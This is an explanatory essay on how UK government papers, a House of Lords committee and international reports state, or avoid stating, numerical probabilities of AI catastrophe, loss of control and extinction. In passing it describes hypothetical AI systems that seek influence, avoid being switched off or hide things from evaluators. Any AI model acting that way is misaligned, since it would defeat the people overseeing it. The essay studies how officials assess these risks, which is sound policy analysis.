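# How official government and international AI risk assessments treat numerical probabilities

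## What a probability means in an official risk assessment

In official AI risk assessments, governments, parliaments and international bodies describe the harms that artificial intelligence may cause and judge how seriously to take them. Since 2023 these assessments have covered disasters as well as everyday harms such as fraud. The disasters are attacks that kill many people, AI systems that nobody can control and, in some documents, the end of humanity. Engineers who assess a dam or an aircraft usually put a number on the chance of failure, but few official bodies have done so for the worst AI outcomes. Some rate the chance in words, some report that experts disagree, and some leave the estimate to the companies that build the systems.

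To compare two risks, an assessor needs to know how probable each harm is and how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A one-in-100 yearly chance of a flood that costs £10 million and a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a flood that costs £1 billion both have an expected loss of £100,000 a year. A very small probability can therefore matter if the harm is severe enough, and so can an error in estimating it. With roughly eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of human extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Not everyone accepts multiplication at such extremes, and many official assessors plot probability and severity on a grid instead of multiplying them.

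The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) takes this two-part view. It says governments asked for the report so that institutions could act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of the risks. Official usage varies, though. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, one of its 2023 frontier AI papers, defines "risk" as "a situation involving exposure to detrimental impacts". This definition leaves out probability, even though the annex later grades the likelihood of a series of developments.

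Much of a flood probability comes from counting. A century of river gauge readings shows how often the water has passed a given mark. AI catastrophes of the kind discussed here can't be counted this way, because none has happened, and extinction could only happen once. Their probabilities are therefore subjective. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly someone believes an event will happen (0.05 and 5% are the same belief). People can still criticize such a number. It has to follow the rules of probability, so an event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it, and it should change when the evidence changes. If a person makes many forecasts, others can check whether the events that the forecaster rated at 10% happened about one time in ten. This check doesn't work for extinction, so a reader can only judge the reasoning behind the figure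 and the forecaster's record on other questions.

### p(doom)

The best-known subjective probability about AI is p(doom), an informal term for a person's own probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Writers in online AI safety circles had used the term for years before journalists picked it up in 2023. "Doom" has no agreed meaning, so the term is less exact than its notation makes it look.

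Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, gave two figures in a single podcast interview that spring, as Fortune (2023) reported. He spoke of "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and of a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. The figures are compatible because they describe different events. The larger figure covered every way humanity might irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He added a 22% chance of a takeover, a 9% chance of mass death by other routes, such as a more destructive war, and a 15% chance of other permanent damage, such as a lasting dystopia, for a total of 46%. In a good share of those futures, most people are still alive.

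Christiano's time span also starts when someone builds the technology, so a minister who wants a probability for the next ten calendar years would need a second estimate, of when that will happen. The figures depend on how people behave, too. Christiano put the probability of a takeover by AI systems that humans themselves build at 15% given the precautions he expected, and at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. A headline of "50% chance of doom" omits the event, the time span and the condition, so readers can't tell what the figure refers to.

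Wording shifts the answers of large groups too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues gave AI researchers different versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 researchers asked how likely AI advances were to cause such an outcome, the median answer was 5%. Among another 661, who were asked about such an outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is part of the first, so no consistent person could rate it more likely. A third version, which 655 researchers answered, added a limit of 100 years, and the median was again 5%. Researchers may expect nearly all the danger within a century, or the time limit may have had little effect on their answers, and the medians are not enough to tell which.

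*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a median answer between 40 and 60% to an adapted version of the broad question. The adapted version added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development, which changes the condition. The audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, and AI had advanced for two more years, so nobody can tell how much of the gap the wording explains.

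### The probability yardstick

British officials had a tool for stating subjective probabilities long before they had to assess AI. The probability yardstick is the UK government's scale that ties set phrases to percentage ranges. The UK government printed it with the 2023 papers in this form:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
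| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

In *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (2018), the decision psychologist Mandeep Dhami traces the idea to Sherman Kent of the CIA, who in 1964 proposed attaching numbers to seven categories of probability phrases. The CIA did not adopt the proposal. Interest revived after the invasion of Iraq, which was based on misleading intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. Defence Intelligence, part of the UK's Ministry of Defence, devised the British scale. Defence Intelligence (2023) dates it to the early 2000s, while Dhami dates both it and its American counterpart to the middle of that decade.

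The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) now maintains the probability yardstick. PHIA is a post with a small team inside the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council. PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* records that the government created the post in 2005, after Lord Butler's 2004 review of the Iraq intelligence. Under PHIA's common standards, analysts should use the yardstick to express probabilities and explain any other wording they choose.

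Intelligence analysts face much the same difficulty as anyone assessing AI. Their questions have answers, but the evidence is partial and sometimes deliberately misleading, so they too work with subjective probabilities. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out why they express these probabilities in words. Most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than the judgement behind it. Tying each phrase to a fixed range of probabilities lets readers understand it as the analyst meant it. It also stops analysts from writing that something "might happen" without indicating how likely it is.

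Dhami cites a study of Canadian analysts who avoided numbers partly because they found them hard to calculate and feared giving a false sense of precision, and partly because others could use the numbers to grade them. A forecast that only says "unlikely" is much harder to grade. The usual grade for a numerical forecast is a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it does not occur and 0.81 if it does.

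The scale has six gaps between its bands, each five points wide, so no phrase covers probabilities between 5 and 10%, for example, or between 20 and 25%. Defence Intelligence says it left the gaps "to avoid a false impression of accuracy". Dhami objected to the gaps in an earlier version because an analyst whose judgement falls into one has to distort it to fit a neighbouring band. The objection seems fair for the 2023 printing, where an analyst who believes the probability is 7% has to move up or down. The UK government's 2025 guidance marks the limits of the bands as approximate. It also starts the lowest band just above 0% and ends the highest just below 100%, so no phrase stands for impossibility or certainty.

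The numerical ranges for the phrases have also changed between editions, so a reader needs the edition that an old assessment used in order to interpret it. In the 2012 version, which Dhami reproduces, "highly unlikely" meant less than 10% and "realistic possibility" meant 25 to 50%.

For AI catastrophe, the lowest band matters most. "Remote chance" covers both one in a million and one in 25, which differ by a factor of 40,000, as does the expected loss from a harm as large as extinction. The band also includes the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Christiano's 10 to 20% becomes "highly unlikely", and a 50-50 chance of doom becomes a "realistic possibility". Many people would not guess that these phrases describe the figures that alarm AI researchers.

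Besides using the yardstick, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on how sound and stable the basis for the probability is. They judge this from their sources, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both give a 50% probability of heads, the first with high confidence and the second with low. In British intelligence practice, weak evidence therefore lowers the confidence rating but does not by itself excuse an analyst from stating a probability.

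### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and loss of control

Official documents use three terms for the gravest AI dangers, and a probability for one cannot stand in for another.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm short of human extinction. The threshold varies between documents. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, for example, sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Another drafter might mean millions of deaths, and a probability estimated for the first threshold would be far too high for the second.

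Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This includes the "permanent and severe disempowerment" described in the survey, in which people might survive but never recover the power to shape the future.

The other two terms describe an amount of harm, but loss of control describes a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is hard or impossible. Bengio and colleagues' definition in their 2026 edition requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition but cautions that even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction or catastrophe. A catastrophe could also occur without loss of control, since people could cause one using AI systems that obey them perfectly.

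Official bodies also define "loss of control" differently. The 2025 edition of the international report defined it as having "no clear path to regaining control", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The same study quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (AI that can do a wide variety of tasks), which describes the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The EU's definition seems to set a lower bar, because a model that ignores one shutdown command might meet it even if engineers regain control within the hour. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, workable definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. Two official bodies could therefore publish different probabilities of "loss of control" while agreeing on how likely any given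 event is.

### The documents and their practices

In the US Congress, the figures that have come up since 2023 are mostly individuals' own estimates. The other documents show five practices:

- Graded words: the UK's frontier AI papers (October 2023) and a House of Lords committee's report on large language models (February 2024).
- Reported disagreement: the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025 and February 2026), whose writers describe what experts dispute and give no figure of their own for catastrophe.
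- Expert polls and scores: official studies that collect experts' probabilities or ratings, and the forecasting research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute that fed into the 2026 international report.
- A duty on developers to estimate: the EU's AI Act (2024) and its code of practice (2025).
- Legal standards with no probability: California's Senate Bill 53 (September 2025) and other states' frontier AI laws.

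## The 2023 UK frontier AI papers: likelihood in words

In the last week of October 2023, the UK government released three papers on the risks of frontier AI, its name for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It was about to host the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and wanted the countries attending to agree on what the risks were. According to the UK Government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), the papers form one report: a discussion paper on capabilities and risks, a security assessment that runs to 2025, and a longer-term outlook by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the prime minister and cabinet. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the release a "watershed moment" because no country had formally summarised these risks before.

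None of the papers contains a number for the chance of an AI catastrophe. This omission needs explaining, because their drafters used numbers and graded phrases for other things.

### Loss of control in the discussion paper

The main document is the UK Government's *Frontier AI*, which names no author and opens with a disclaimer that it "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government). Eight outside experts commented on the draft, but the disclaimer states that they did not necessarily agree with the result. At least one of them, Paul Christiano, had already given a numerical probability, a "50-50 chance of doom" that made the news that spring.

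The drafters describe two routes to loss of control. People might increasingly hand over decisions to AI systems until taking them back becomes too hard, or AI systems might themselves act to gain influence. The second route would require a system with both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The drafters call the likelihood of losing control "controversial". They write that many experts think it very low, and that some argue the subject distracts from present harms. But many experts worry that losing control "is a real possibility" and that the loss could be permanent and catastrophic.

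The drafters don't say how many experts "many" means for either group. For the doubters, the notes cite one magazine article, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. For the worried, they cite Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 AI professors signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatures don't show that the worried group is larger, because people who find a danger far-fetched seldom organise petitions about it.

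Neither note gives a probability, so a reader can't tell how much the two groups disagree, or whether they disagree at all. Two experts who both believe the chance is 3% may describe it differently, one as very low and the other, given what is at stake, as a real possibility. The probability yardstick doesn't help, because neither phrase is on it. The closest match to "real possibility" is "realistic possibility", which means 40 to 50%, and nothing in the notes supports a figure that high.

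The conclusion sets the question of likelihood aside: "Regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research". This is a reasonable argument for research, which costs little compared with the harm in question and may produce a better estimate of the likelihood. It is a weaker guide to how much research to fund, because a department dividing a budget between loss of control, AI-assisted fraud and biological weapons needs some view of how probable each one is.

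The drafters did report figures on a related question, how soon human-level AI might arrive. They write that the median machine learning researcher in some surveys gave it a greater than 10% chance by 2035, and that some forecasts based on computing costs and research spending also exceeded 10%. They add that the surveys have critics and that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect such systems within twenty years.

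### "Highly unlikely" in the GO-Science paper

GO-Science prepared the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) between April and September 2023, with help from more than 50 experts. The paper is marked "Not a statement of government policy", and this line heads every page of the PDF version, the UK Government's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). In the summary, GO-Science writes that, given the uncertainty, "there is insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it is "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". (A misaligned system can pursue its objective in ways its developers did not intend.) GO-Science adds in the next sentence that "many experts see this as highly unlikely".

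The wording is different in paragraph 87, in the body of the paper, where many experts see "a risk with very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised". The two versions mean much the same in everyday English but not on the yardstick, where "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20%. "Very low likelihood" isn't on the scale and would fit best under "remote chance", which stops at 5%. Read this way, the doubters' estimate is at least twice as high in the summary as in the body. The summary's wording would also put their estimate above the median answer of 5% from AI researchers in the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues.

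It is unclear whether GO-Science adopted the yardstick, and so whether anyone should read it this way. The scale appears under its own name after the last numbered paragraph, but GO-Science does not tell readers to interpret the wording by it. Some of GO-Science's own judgements use the scale's vocabulary. For example, it is "almost certain" that frontier models will become more capable, provided that their makers keep getting the data, computing power, money and skills they need. "Highly unlikely", however, reports other experts' views, and nothing suggests that they were using the scale. Most likely somebody shortened paragraph 87 for the summary and had no percentage in mind. But a civil servant who uses the yardstick every week and finds it printed at the back would have good reason to read the phrase as 10 to 20%.

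It is also unclear what the experts find unlikely. The sentence about ruling out an existential threat is conditional, so two probabilities are involved:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI is misaligned, misused or poorly controlled) × P(catastrophe, given that it is)

(This assumes that catastrophe can't happen without one of those failures.) If both factors were 30%, the chance of catastrophe would be 9%. An expert who calls "this" highly unlikely could mean the second factor or the product. GO-Science also defines existential risk more broadly than usual, in a note, as "a risk of human extinction or societal collapse", and a society that collapses may recover. An expert could therefore give a higher probability for GO-Science's event than for extinction or permanent disempowerment.

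GO-Science gives no source or count for the "many experts" with the low estimate. The "others" in paragraph 87 are also sceptics, who worry that nobody can independently test hypothetical scenarios or that attention will drift from more certain risks. Paragraph 86 does mention calls for governments to treat the risk as a global priority. Still, a reader who only had Annex A would not learn that, according to the discussion paper, many experts consider permanent loss of control a real possibility.

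The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) gave policymakers five scenarios set in 2030 instead of probabilities. In one, AI disappoints its investors. In another, a company claims to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and evaluators can't tell whether the system is hiding things from them. "Scenarios are not predictions", GO-Science writes, and it attaches no likelihood to any of them. It deliberately left out pleasant futures so that officials could test their plans against trouble. A plan that works in all five scenarios is useful whichever one occurs. A later update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, reports that departments use the scenarios widely. However, the method falls short as a substitute for estimating existential risk, because the scenarios include the fear of extinction or collapse but none ends in either, so officials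 can't test their plans against those outcomes.

### GO-Science's reasons for distrusting figures

GO-Science didn't explain why it gave no probability for an existential threat, but it did say why it distrusted numerical forecasts about AI in general. Paragraph 20 begins, "Quantitative forecasting is a limited tool". Forecasters have to make assumptions about the future and may miss factors that matter. They often draw on a narrow pool of expertise and often overestimate or underestimate technological progress. For example, a numerical forecast for AI may leave out what people could achieve by combining several AI systems, or how laws, workplace culture and public acceptance will affect the use of AI.

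Most of these fair warnings also apply to likelihoods expressed in words. An expert who judges that a catastrophe has "very low likelihood" also makes assumptions about future laws and combinations of AI systems. Leaving out the number makes those assumptions harder to see. GO-Science also writes that quantitative forecasting "is stronger when combined with qualitative insight", which supports giving a figure together with the reasoning behind it.

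In paragraph 21, GO-Science says that researchers have polled experts, business leaders and the public since the early 1970s about when AI will reach particular abilities. The results are hard to compare because the questions and definitions vary, and some surveys have small samples, poor design or a biased selection of respondents. The inconsistent medians in Grace and colleagues' survey support this criticism. These problems are a good reason to print the question next to the answer and to treat the answer as rough. They would justify omitting the results only if the surveys were no better than guesswork, which GO-Science doesn't claim.

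GO-Science writes in paragraphs 31 and 32 that many of the experts who say AGI is imminent have a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally can't examine the models' inner workings. Companies need investors and users, and a reputation for building powerful models attracts both. GO-Science judges these incentives "highly likely" to influence what industry figures say in public and in private.

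That is a sound reason to discount a company's forecast of its own success, but its implications for estimates of catastrophe are less clear. A firm might exaggerate the danger to make its technology seem powerful, or play it down to avoid regulation, and GO-Science doesn't discuss which incentive is stronger. Some of its own advisers had such interests too. The acknowledgements list seven people from Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, along with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and a much larger number of academics and officials.

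Despite these warnings, paragraph 33 cites surveys from 2011 to 2022 that gave human-level AI a 50% chance of existing by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068. The experts GO-Science spoke to gave dates for a first AGI that ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. GO-Science says in a note that this was not a representative sample but that it "effectively highlights the current level of uncertainty amongst experts".

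GO-Science could have treated existential risk as it treated human-level AI, by giving a range of estimates and noting that they deserve little weight. It knew such estimates existed, because its references include an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether half of AI researchers really see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone. Mitchell's doubts about that figure may be why GO-Science left it out, but the surveys of human-level AI had the same kinds of weakness, and GO-Science still printed their figures.

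### Graded threats in the security assessment

The UK government's Annex B covers the safety and security risks of generative AI up to 2025. It also names no author. Its sources include intelligence assessments as well as research and expert opinion, and it reads like an intelligence product, with short numbered judgements and the yardstick printed at the end. Again there is no sentence that adopts the scale, but here the wording follows it closely:

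| Judgement for the period to 2025 | Phrase | Range on the printed yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI lets less skilled attackers mount attacks that were beyond them before | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Criminals take up generative AI as fast as the general population | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Generative AI speeds up some related technologies, such as quantum computing | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
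| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Open-source models become more capable than the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |

The last row uses the same phrase as the summary of Annex A. A reader who applied the scale to both annexes would conclude that many experts thought an existential threat from AI was about as probable as open-source models overtaking the commercial leaders by 2025, a comparison that surely nobody in government intended.

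The drafters write that near-term threats were "challenging to assess" because of rapid progress, the lack of an agreed way to measure AI models and the models' wide range of capabilities. They therefore kept to the key risks, left out military uses and stopped at 2025, which gave them questions specific enough to grade.

The drafters grade the likelihood of fewer claims as the harms get worse, however. On chemical, biological and radiological weapons, they write that generative AI "can be used to assemble knowledge" for attacks and that it "could accelerate" the fall of other barriers. They say with near-certainty that attackers will still depend on physical supply chains, which will impede sophisticated attacks. They don't say how likely anyone is to carry out such an attack with AI's help. Their overall verdict, "The aggregate risk is significant", doesn't correspond to any term on the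 likelihood scale.

### Why cyber threats received grades and existential risk did not

No paper explains the difference in treatment, but the drafters' professional habits probably account for some of it. Intelligence assessors have to state how likely things are. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for instance, says in a later assessment of AI and cyber threats that it uses the yardstick every time it makes an "assessment, judgement, or prediction". GO-Science describes its own task as summarising "expert perspectives and the latest evidence", so its officials can consider the task done once they have reported that experts disagree.

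The questions also differed. The question of whether generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025 specified an event and a deadline. GO-Science's question about an existential threat had no deadline, and a probability without a deadline is of little use to a planner. The evidence differed too, because criminals were already using AI to write scams when the assessors began work, whereas the systems that might threaten humanity did not yet exist.

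These differences make an estimate harder and less certain, but not impossible. An intelligence analyst would have given one with a low confidence rating. GO-Science had already set its scenarios in 2030, so it could have asked its 50 experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or societal collapse by then, and reported the spread of answers. The probabilities might have been tiny, which would have surprised many people who read the headlines.

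### The case for "cannot rule out", and the objection

A good defence of GO-Science's phrase is that a government can justify some precautions against a large enough harm without knowing its probability, as long as the probability isn't negligible. Rishi Sunak (2023) made this argument in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said that however uncertain and unlikely the risks were, the consequences would be "incredibly serious", so leaders had a duty to act. He had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety. If that money lowered the probability of human extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at £12,500 each. A minister who accepts this calculation doesn't need to know whether the original risk was 0.1% or 10%.

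The phrase also stays within what the evidence of 2023 could support. Some experts said that an AI catastrophe would never happen, and GO-Science answered that nobody could show this. It said that for such a catastrophe to happen, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. Readers can look for signs of each condition, which they couldn't do with only a percentage.

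The objection is that "insufficient evidence to rule out" fits almost any probability, from one in a million to 90%. Suppose one reader of the summary believes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% and another believes that it is 30%. The sentence is true whichever of them is right, so neither has a reason to change their estimate. Only a reader who had thought the risk was zero learns anything from it. Evidence can also hardly ever rule out a future event completely, so GO-Science could have written the same sentence about computers in the early 1970s, and it will probably still be true in 2070.

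The defence works for modest measures and the objection for drastic ones. A £100 million taskforce makes sense across a huge range of probabilities. A ban on training larger models might make sense at 10% and look absurd at one in a million, and GO-Science's sentence doesn't help readers choose between those figures. This leaves policymakers a lot of room. In his speech, Prime Minister Sunak used the uncertainty to justify both the taskforce and a new AI Safety Institute, but also to justify not rushing to regulate, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand.

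### The prime minister's wording and the press

In the speech, Sunak said that loss of control might happen "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". This is more reassuring than the discussion paper, which reported that some experts saw a real possibility and others a very low likelihood. Sunak added that some experts think it will never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it for now. But he also read out the experts' statement that compares the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The reassurance and the warning can both be true of an improbable disaster, but without a probability it is hard to see how they fit together.

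Journalists chose one side or the other for their headlines. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* led with pandemics and war and put the line about losing sleep in the body text. In the Spectator's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, James Heale (2023) suggested that "Dr Doom" was a fitting nickname for the prime minister at some points in the speech. The BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns* led with the near-term danger and, later in the article, quoted the "very low likelihood" from paragraph 87.

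Some of the qualifications changed in City AM's coverage. The full headline of *No10* has the prime minister's office saying "We can't rule out" an existential threat, although the article says the contents are not government policy. The article also attributes the "highly unlikely" judgement to experts in the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). GO-Science had only reported that many experts held this view, so City AM presented a summary of outside opinion as an official estimate.

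The Irish news site The Journal reported in *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* that the GO-Science paper rested on sources "including UK intelligence". GO-Science describes its sources as conversations with experts and desk research. The mistake was easy to make because the government said in its press release that "the report", meaning all three papers together, drew on intelligence assessments. The government tied those assessments specifically to Annex B, which doesn't discuss existential risk. The mistake made it appear that the intelligence agencies backed the statement that a threat to humanity couldn't be ruled out.

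## How Parliament and the UK's risk registers have rated AI catastrophe

The 2023 papers reported what experts thought about an AI catastrophe but gave no view of their own. Three months later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, made up of 13 members of the UK Parliament's unelected upper chamber, published a report that did. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) gives the committee's view of how likely catastrophic and existential risks were, and within how many years.

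The committee examined how large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would develop over the next three years. It took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written submissions. It concluded that the government had moved "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and should pay more attention to commercial opportunities and near-term harms. This advice makes most sense if the gravest dangers are improbable, so it depends heavily on the committee's likelihood ratings.

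### The committee's harm table

The committee found little consistency in how governments and researchers describe AI risk. It therefore borrowed the severity scale of the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023), a public list of the most serious emergencies that officials plan for:

| Level | Economic damage, in pounds | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions | 1 to 8 | 1 to 17 |
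| Limited | Tens of millions | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The committee expected the most immediate security harms from LLMs, such as cyber attacks, terrorism and disinformation, to be minor to moderate. It outlined a reasonable worst-case scenario for each, meaning one that is severe but plausible. For disinformation, the scenario was interference that undermines confidence in a national election and leads to a long dispute about the result. The committee didn't say how likely any of these scenarios was.

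Each death threshold in the table is about five times the one before it, but the top level has no upper limit, so an accident that kills 1,001 people gets the same label as one that kills everyone in Britain. If the thresholds kept rising fivefold, an accident that killed the whole population of about 69 million would be six levels higher. The committee therefore left existential risk out of the table and rated it separately.

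### Catastrophic risk: "not likely within three years"

The committee judged that catastrophic risks were "not likely within three years", though it did not rule them out. It considered three routes among the most plausible: a model that helps attackers release a biological or chemical agent, AI-built tools for destructive cyber attacks, and the sudden failure of a model that helps run the water, gas or electricity supply.

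The chapter defines a catastrophe in two ways. In the body, it might involve more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" more than £10 billion in damage. In the conclusion, it means thousands of deaths in the UK and tens of billions of pounds in damage. A cyber attack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would meet only the first definition. A catastrophe is less probable if it must involve both kinds of harm than if either is enough, and the committee applied "not likely" to the definition that requires both.

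As evidence, the committee cites oral testimony and five written submissions. Three are from companies that sell LLMs (Microsoft, Google and OpenAI), and the other two are from the Royal Academy of Engineering and the government's technology department. The committee warns that some organisations may have an interest in playing the risks up or down, but it doesn't say whether it gave the companies' evidence less weight.

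Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that experts understood the warning signs of a pandemic well but had not yet spelled out any for AI catastrophes. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and of possible warning indicators. The blind spot also weakens the committee's forecast, because the absence of warning signs is poor evidence that no catastrophe is coming if nobody knows what those signs would be. The committee did not include a confidence rating that would have shown this weakness.

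Another witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said that industries such as nuclear power have to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that LLM developers couldn't do so. The committee reported this and asked for mandatory safety tests of "high-risk high-impact" models, but it did not recommend that developers estimate the likelihood of such a failure.

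### The evidence on existential risk

The committee starts its discussion of existential risk with a scenario in which governments and companies build highly capable AI into important systems to gain a political, economic or military advantage, and people then lose control of the AI. The committee says that systems capable of posing such a risk do not yet exist and that experts do not agree on how likely the risk is in the long term.

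Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the LLM company Cohere, did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Russell agreed that LLMs were not on the direct path to superintelligence, but called them "a piece of the puzzle". He thought they still could not make and carry out long-term plans, which a system would probably need to do to overcome human resistance. He couldn't say "with any certainty" that researchers would take more than 20 years to fix such shortcomings.

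The committee doesn't report a probability from either witness. Both were talking about LLMs, but the committee's rating of existential risk wasn't limited to them. Blunsom's remark supports a low rating. Russell's is compatible with almost any rating for the next ten years, because someone who can't rule out a breakthrough within 20 years may still think one within ten is very unlikely. The only percentage in this part of the chapter is a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, which the government's 2023 discussion paper cites from some surveys.

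In paragraph 154, the committee concludes that the evidence "indicates a non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risks materialising. It says it is "almost certain" that they will not do so within three years, and that it "seems highly likely" that they will not within the next decade. The committee doesn't explain how it got from the evidence to these ratings.

The formal conclusion that follows, paragraph 155, keeps the ratings for three and ten years but drops "remote chance" and the cautious "seems". The executive summary omits all the ratings for existential risk and calls wider concerns about it "exaggerated". The summary doesn't give the probability that worried people believe or the one that the evidence supports, and a reader needs both to judge whether the concerns are exaggerated.

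### Why the ratings clash on the yardstick

A catastrophe that happens within three years also happens within ten, and one that happens within ten years also happens at some time. The probabilities must therefore rise, or at least not fall, as the period lengthens:

P(within 3 years) ≤ P(within 10 years) ≤ P(ever)

The probability yardstick turns the committee's phrases into these figures:

| Committee's wording | Chance that it doesn't happen | Chance that it does |
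|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" not within three years | 95–100% | 0–5% |
| "Highly likely" not within a decade | 80–90% | 10–20% |
| "Remote chance" of happening, with no deadline | 95–100% | 0–5% |

If an event has at least a 10% chance of happening within ten years, its chance of ever happening can't be 5% or less. The ten-year figure is also hard to reconcile with the committee's call for calm. The median answer in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers was 5%, with no deadline. By the yardstick, the peers who called concerns about existential risk exaggerated put the probability at 10% or more for the next decade alone, at least twice the survey's median.

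The 2023 register's version of the scale barely helps. It gives "highly unlikely" as 5 to 25%, which leaves no gap above "remote chance". If "highly likely not to happen" means the same as "highly unlikely to happen", the ten-year chance could be as low as 5%. That would fit "remote chance" only if both probabilities were exactly 5% and all the danger fell within the first decade.

It is unclear whether the committee meant its words in this technical sense. Nothing in its discussion of existential risk ties them to percentages. The committee says it is adopting the register's severity scale, which it calls "a helpful yardstick", but it doesn't mention the likelihood scale in the same chapter of the register. Still, the wording looks borrowed from the government's probability yardstick. Elsewhere the committee writes of a "realistic possibility" of sudden leaps in capability, which is a stock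 phrase from that yardstick, and it cites the government's 2023 security assessment, which includes the probability yardstick.

In everyday English the ratings don't conflict. Someone who is 98% sure that no catastrophe will happen within ten years can call that "highly likely" and also put the chance of a catastrophe at any time at 4%, which is remote. The survey evidence also fits this reading better. If human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, and an existential catastrophe requires such AI, the chance of a catastrophe by then is at most 10%. If such AI had a 10% chance of causing one, that chance would be 1%.

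The committee probably meant something of this order, but readers can't confirm that from its wording. A civil servant who knows the yardstick would take the ten-year chance to be around 15%, and a member of the public might take it to be 1%, a fifteenfold difference in expected deaths. The readings can differ this much because the committee used the yardstick's words without saying whether its ranges apply. If it had used percentages, anyone checking the draft could easily have caught the clash, because 15% is more than 5%.

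### The government's reply and the Lords debate

The committee recommended that the government publish a classification of AI risks and an AI risk register. It thought the register should align with the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document on which the National Risk Register is based. It wrote that the lack of an agreed framework made it hard to judge how large the problems were and which should come first.

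Donelan (2024), then technology secretary, sent the government's response on 17 April. A new team in the technology department, the Central AI Risk Function, was already developing an AI Risk Register to cover both immediate and catastrophic risks, and was working with the Cabinet Office to make it consistent with the National Security Risk Assessment. In the response's section on risk, the government did not promise to publish the register. The response defines catastrophic risks as those that could have "widespread and extreme impacts" if nobody mitigates them, without the committee's threshold of 1,000 deaths.

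Donelan neither accepted nor disputed the committee's likelihood ratings. The response gives a single answer to 14 findings and recommendations on risk, and that answer does not mention existential risk. Stowell (2024), the committee's chair, wrote back on 2 May that she was pleased the government agreed with the committee's "assessment of the stakes, trends and overarching approach". This agreement can't have included the ratings "remote chance" or "highly likely", because the government had given no opinion on them.

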